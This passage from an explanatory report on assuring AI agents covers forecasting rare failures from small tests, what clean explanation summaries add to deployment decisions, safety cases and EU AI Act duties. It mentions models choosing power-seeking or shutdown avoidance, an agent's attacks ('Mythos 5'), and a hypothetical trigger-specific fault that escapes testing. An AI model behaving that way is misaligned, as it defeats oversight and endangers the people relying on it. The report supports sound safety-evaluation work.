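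These probabilities contain more information than a count of failures. If every test request produces a safe answer, the count is zero whether the riskiest request had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues can measure even tiny probabilities when the behaviour is a specific piece of text, because the model assigns a probability to each successive word. The forecast then takes four steps:

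1. Measure *p*(*x*) for each test request and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*(*x*)), which rises with the risk.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the share of requests that score higher: log(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
3. To forecast the riskiest of *n* requests, set the share to 1/*n*. This gives ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
4. Convert the score back to a probability: *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

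The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p*(*n*) by the same factor. For example, if the estimated probability from a test of 1,000 requests is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000, then each tenfold increase halves the exponent.

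| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

A tester who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast is that 100,000 requests will probably include one that fails about a tenth of the time.

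Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

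Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. They wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions under each one. When no prompt in the test set had made the model favour the bad action, their forecasts of that action's highest probability across the larger set were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations. The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its attacks supports this caution.

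The forecasts assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source and differ only in number. But people who want dangerous information may change their requests when the model refuses, and users may find new ways to use the model. The forecasts also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, so a forecast for billions of requests from a test of 1,000 would go far beyond their evidence.

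Agents add a practical problem. An attack like Mythos 5's can take many forms over a long run, so a tester can't read its probability off a single sentence and would have to repeat each task many times and count the attacks. Repeating 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, and a task with a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack would usually still show none. If fewer than ten tasks showed any attacks, the tester wouldn't have enough data to fit the line. Yang and colleagues' version of importance sampling for language models would need less extrapolation, but it too gives only rough estimates.

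The forecast also cannot predict a failure whose cause is absent from the test requests. Suppose a model always attacks when its notes mention one particular piece of software, and otherwise behaves normally. If none of the test requests mentions that software, the ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, will be the same as for a model without the fault.

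## How much should a clean summary change a deployment decision?

A summary is clean if the reviewer finds nothing wrong in it. How much it should reassure her depends on how likely a serious flaw was before she looked and how likely she was to catch one.

Suppose 20 of every 100 agents that reach a final review have a serious flaw that rarely causes a failure. The summary shows such a flaw 30% of the time, and the reviewer notices it in 40% of those cases, so she catches 12% of the flawed agents. If she passes every sound agent, she rejects an average of 2.4 agents out of 100 and passes 97.6, of which 17.6 are flawed. A clean summary therefore lowers the chance that an agent is flawed from 20% to about 18%.

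In general, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a flaw after a clean summary as

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

where *p* is the chance of a flaw before the review, *d* is the share of flawed agents that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of sound agents that she wrongly rejects. The table starts from *p* = 20% and *f* = 0 each time.

| Evidence, with nothing wrong found | Flawed agents caught | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
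|---|---|---|
| Summary, rare flaw (shown 30%, noticed 40%) | 12% | 18% |
| The same summary with a perfect reader | 30% | 15% |
| Summary, frequent flaw (shown 95%, noticed 80%) | 76% | 6% |
| Summary of 50 runs, flaw that causes one failure in 1,000 | 2% | 19.7% |
| 3,000 runs checked by a program, same flaw | 95% | 1.2% |

The 30% in the first row is a high estimate. If a flaw causes one failure in 1,000 episodes, the developer would have to record 357 episodes for a 30% chance of capturing a failure, and the summary would have to include a failure whenever one was recorded. The last row assumes that the program recognises every failure.

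Most flaws that survive until a final review are rare. Suppose 15 of the 20 flawed agents have a rare flaw and five have a frequent one. A clean summary lowers the overall chance of a flaw from 20% to 15%, but rare flaws then make up 92% of the remaining risk, up from 75%.

### When would the change affect the decision?

Suppose deploying a sound agent brings a benefit of 1, and deploying a flawed one does harm *H*. Deployment is worthwhile on average if the chance of a flaw times *H* is less than the chance that the agent is sound. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, *H* has to be below 4, and if it is 18%, below about 4.5. A clean summary for a rare flaw therefore changes the decision only if *H* is between 4 and about 4.5. For a frequent flaw, the range is from 4 to about 17.

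Serious failures often do far more harm than that. If *H* is 100, the chance of a flaw has to be below 1%, and either summary leaves it well above that. Even the 3,000 clean runs leave it slightly above 1%.

A summary that reveals a flaw has a much larger effect than a clean one. The reviewer in this example never rejects a sound agent, so a rejection raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 100%.

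### Which of these numbers has anyone measured?

The 20% is a guess. A developer could estimate this figure from its own record, using Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a series of successful products. If three earlier products all met their safety targets and the next one resembles them, the formula gives a 20% chance that the next one will miss its target.

A summary shows a rare flaw only if a failure is recorded and the selection method then picks it. We can calculate the chance of recording a failure from an assumed failure rate. How often the method picks a recorded failure depends on the agent and the method, and none of the human studies measured this for rare flaws.

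Solomon and colleagues came closest to measuring how often people notice a flaw. Their participants rejected 42% or 73% of unhelpful updates, depending on the board they watched, close to the 40% and 80% in the example. But those updates were judged unhelpful by their average scores, so these rates don't measure how well people spot a rare failure. An organisation that tests its own reviewers on agents with known flaws would need about 92 such reviews to estimate a 40% rate to within ten percentage points.

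The assumption that sound agents always pass is certainly too optimistic, since a single clip led people to mark down the best Frogger agent in Amitai and Amir's study. If the reviewer rejects 12% of sound agents and 12% of flawed ones, a clean summary leaves the chance of a flaw unchanged at 20%.

### Where explanations fit in a safety case

A developer who wants approval for an agent has to combine such evidence into an argument. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has to include the relevant information, the reasons it provides enough assurance, and the conditions in which the argument holds.

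*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a common way to build a safety case. The developer starts with a top *claim*, uses an *argument* to break it into sub-claims, and keeps dividing these until *evidence* directly supports each one.

The top claim for a driving agent might be that it is safe enough to use on motorways in daylight with a person ready to take over. Global explanations can contribute to each of the sub-claims below in different ways.

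| Sub-claim | What a global explanation can contribute | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the main dangers | A behaviour that nobody had listed, such as pulling out in front of faster cars | Accident records and a systematic search for failures |
| The conditions of use exclude situations that the agent handles badly | A map or graph of where it acts badly | Tests at the edges of the permitted conditions |
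| The person will take over when necessary | A rule such as "take over in the leftmost lane" | Trials with drivers, including how quickly they react |
| Serious collisions occur in fewer than one run in 10,000 | Ideas for situations to test | A count of failures over enough runs, or a proof |

A developer might support the last sub-claim by pointing out that a competent reviewer studied a summary and found no failures. The developer would also need to show that the reviewer would probably have found a failure if the agent failed more often than the limit allows. In the earlier example with 50 runs, the agent failed ten times as often as this limit, and the reviewer still missed the problem 98% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need about 30,000 clean runs under the stated conditions for 95% confidence. A written summary could report those runs, but the evidence would be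 the number of clean runs, and the description of the agent's habits would add nothing to it.

### What does assurance guidance ask of explanations?

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, published guidance for this kind of argument in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It takes developers through six stages, from deciding what the learned component is responsible for to testing it inside the finished system. Each stage ends with a template for part of the safety case.

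In AMLAS, the safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness, meaning how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. Interpretability is optional. Hawkins and colleagues call it a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a system, but want it treated as a safety requirement only if developers can clearly link it to safety outcomes. There would be such a link if a driver relied on a summary to decide when to take over. The AMLAS template states the claims for performance and robustness and leaves a placeholder for others, such as interpretability.

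Developers who make interpretability a safety requirement have to verify it like any other. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts could evaluate the explanations in the setting where people will use them. Their example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease and produces a labelled map of each scan. Testers could show clinicians the map without the diagnosis to see whether the map is clear enough. This would test whether people can use the explanation, but the developer would still need to check separately that it matches what the model does.

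AMLAS mainly concerns models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to reinforcement learning. They replace the datasets with plans for training, testing and verification, and a separate team writes the verification plan without showing it to the developers. The main documents they list for the six stages include requirements, logs and test results, but no explanation of the policy. They suggest, though, that a model checker might reveal a habit, such as staying close to objects, that helps engineers understand the test results.

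The demonstration uses a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The developers tested it 1,000 times. The verification team then ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
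| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the general tests but missed two near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise the team to revise its plans. A summary that showed the vehicle struggling near obstacles could have given the team a reason to run the third set of trials, but it could not have shown which requirements the vehicle would miss.

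The passes in the general tests are also weaker evidence than they look. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The 57.6% result could likewise have missed 60% by chance. Many missions could have exceeded 20 time steps in unsafe zones even though the average was 15.5.

Engineers can write a safety case without any explanation of the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, although the system provides no explanations of its models' outputs. The paper still describes explainability as particularly important to safety arguments, because an assessor has to understand the model.

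### What does EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions stating the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

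The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to enable the people overseeing a system to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

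Neither article mentions global explanations, and a global explanation alone would probably not satisfy either. A good summary could help a deployer understand an agent's limitations and foresee dangerous circumstances. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13, lists several of the article's points that explainability techniques can help meet. But a set of clips contains no accuracy figures and doesn't provide a way to stop the agent. The wording about explaining "its output" also seems closer to local explanations. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, cites a technical definition of explainability as the level of understanding of how a system arrived at a given result.

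A provider could probably also comply without a global explanation, if its instructions, test results and monitoring tools gave the people in charge enough information. The articles are mainly about helping people use a system, whereas a reviewer before deployment has to decide whether anyone should use it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original date for stand-alone systems. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

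The amendment also moved machinery to a list of products covered mostly by their own sector's law. The Commission must therefore add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot with a learned policy would have to meet them.

The technical standard for human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. It has sections on testing for automation bias and on helping people interpret outputs. If the final version keeps the section on automation bias, providers that follow it may have to test whether an explanation makes people rely on a system too much.

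### Should regulators require an explanation?

Supporters of a requirement can argue that explanations may reveal a fault that nobody thought to define, such as passing a stopped school bus. A review also costs far less than a serious accident. With the figures above, a review catches a rare flaw in 2.4% of agents, so it is worthwhile if stopping a flawed agent is worth more than about 42 times the cost of a review. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adds that a precise and correct explanation would let a certifying authority assess a system with a proper understanding of its design.

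The same white paper gives the main reason for doubt, which is that developers may be unable to produce such explanations, and in 2021 concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. If regulators simply demanded an explanation, a developer could try several methods and submit the explanation that made its agent look best. To prevent this, a regulator could specify how developers must sample the recordings, let reviewers request clips they choose, and demand fidelity figures for dangerous states.

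Opponents' more serious worry is that a clean summary may replace better evidence. Suppose again that 20 of 100 agents have a flaw that causes one failure in 1,000 episodes, and that the developer normally tests each agent in 3,000 episodes. These tests miss about 5% of the flawed agents, so on average 0.99 of them get through. If summaries independently catch 12% of the flawed agents, that number falls to 0.87. But if clean summaries persuade the developer to skip the tests for just 1% of the agents that have them, it rises to 1.04, which is higher than it would be without summaries.

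Nobody has measured how often reviewers cut tests short after seeing a clean summary. Experiments in which summaries made people more confident but no more accurate suggest that this could happen. Putting the summary into a safety case would not necessarily prevent it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports that critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

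A defender of explanations can answer that this calculation includes only failures the test program can detect. If nobody has defined the failure, the 3,000 episodes catch none of the 20 flawed agents, while the summary still catches 2.4. Whether the summary is worth more than the tests therefore depends on how many of the remaining flaws are of a kind nobody has defined, and on whether using summaries actually reduces testing.

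An organisation can control the second of these by fixing the test programme before anyone sees the summary. It can then use the summary to add tests, restrict the conditions of use or block deployment, but never to remove a test. Under this rule, a clean summary doesn't count in the agent's favour, and reviewing the summary can still catch flaws that the tests miss. The rule doesn't prevent over-trust after deployment, when a driver who has seen a clean summary may watch the road less carefully.
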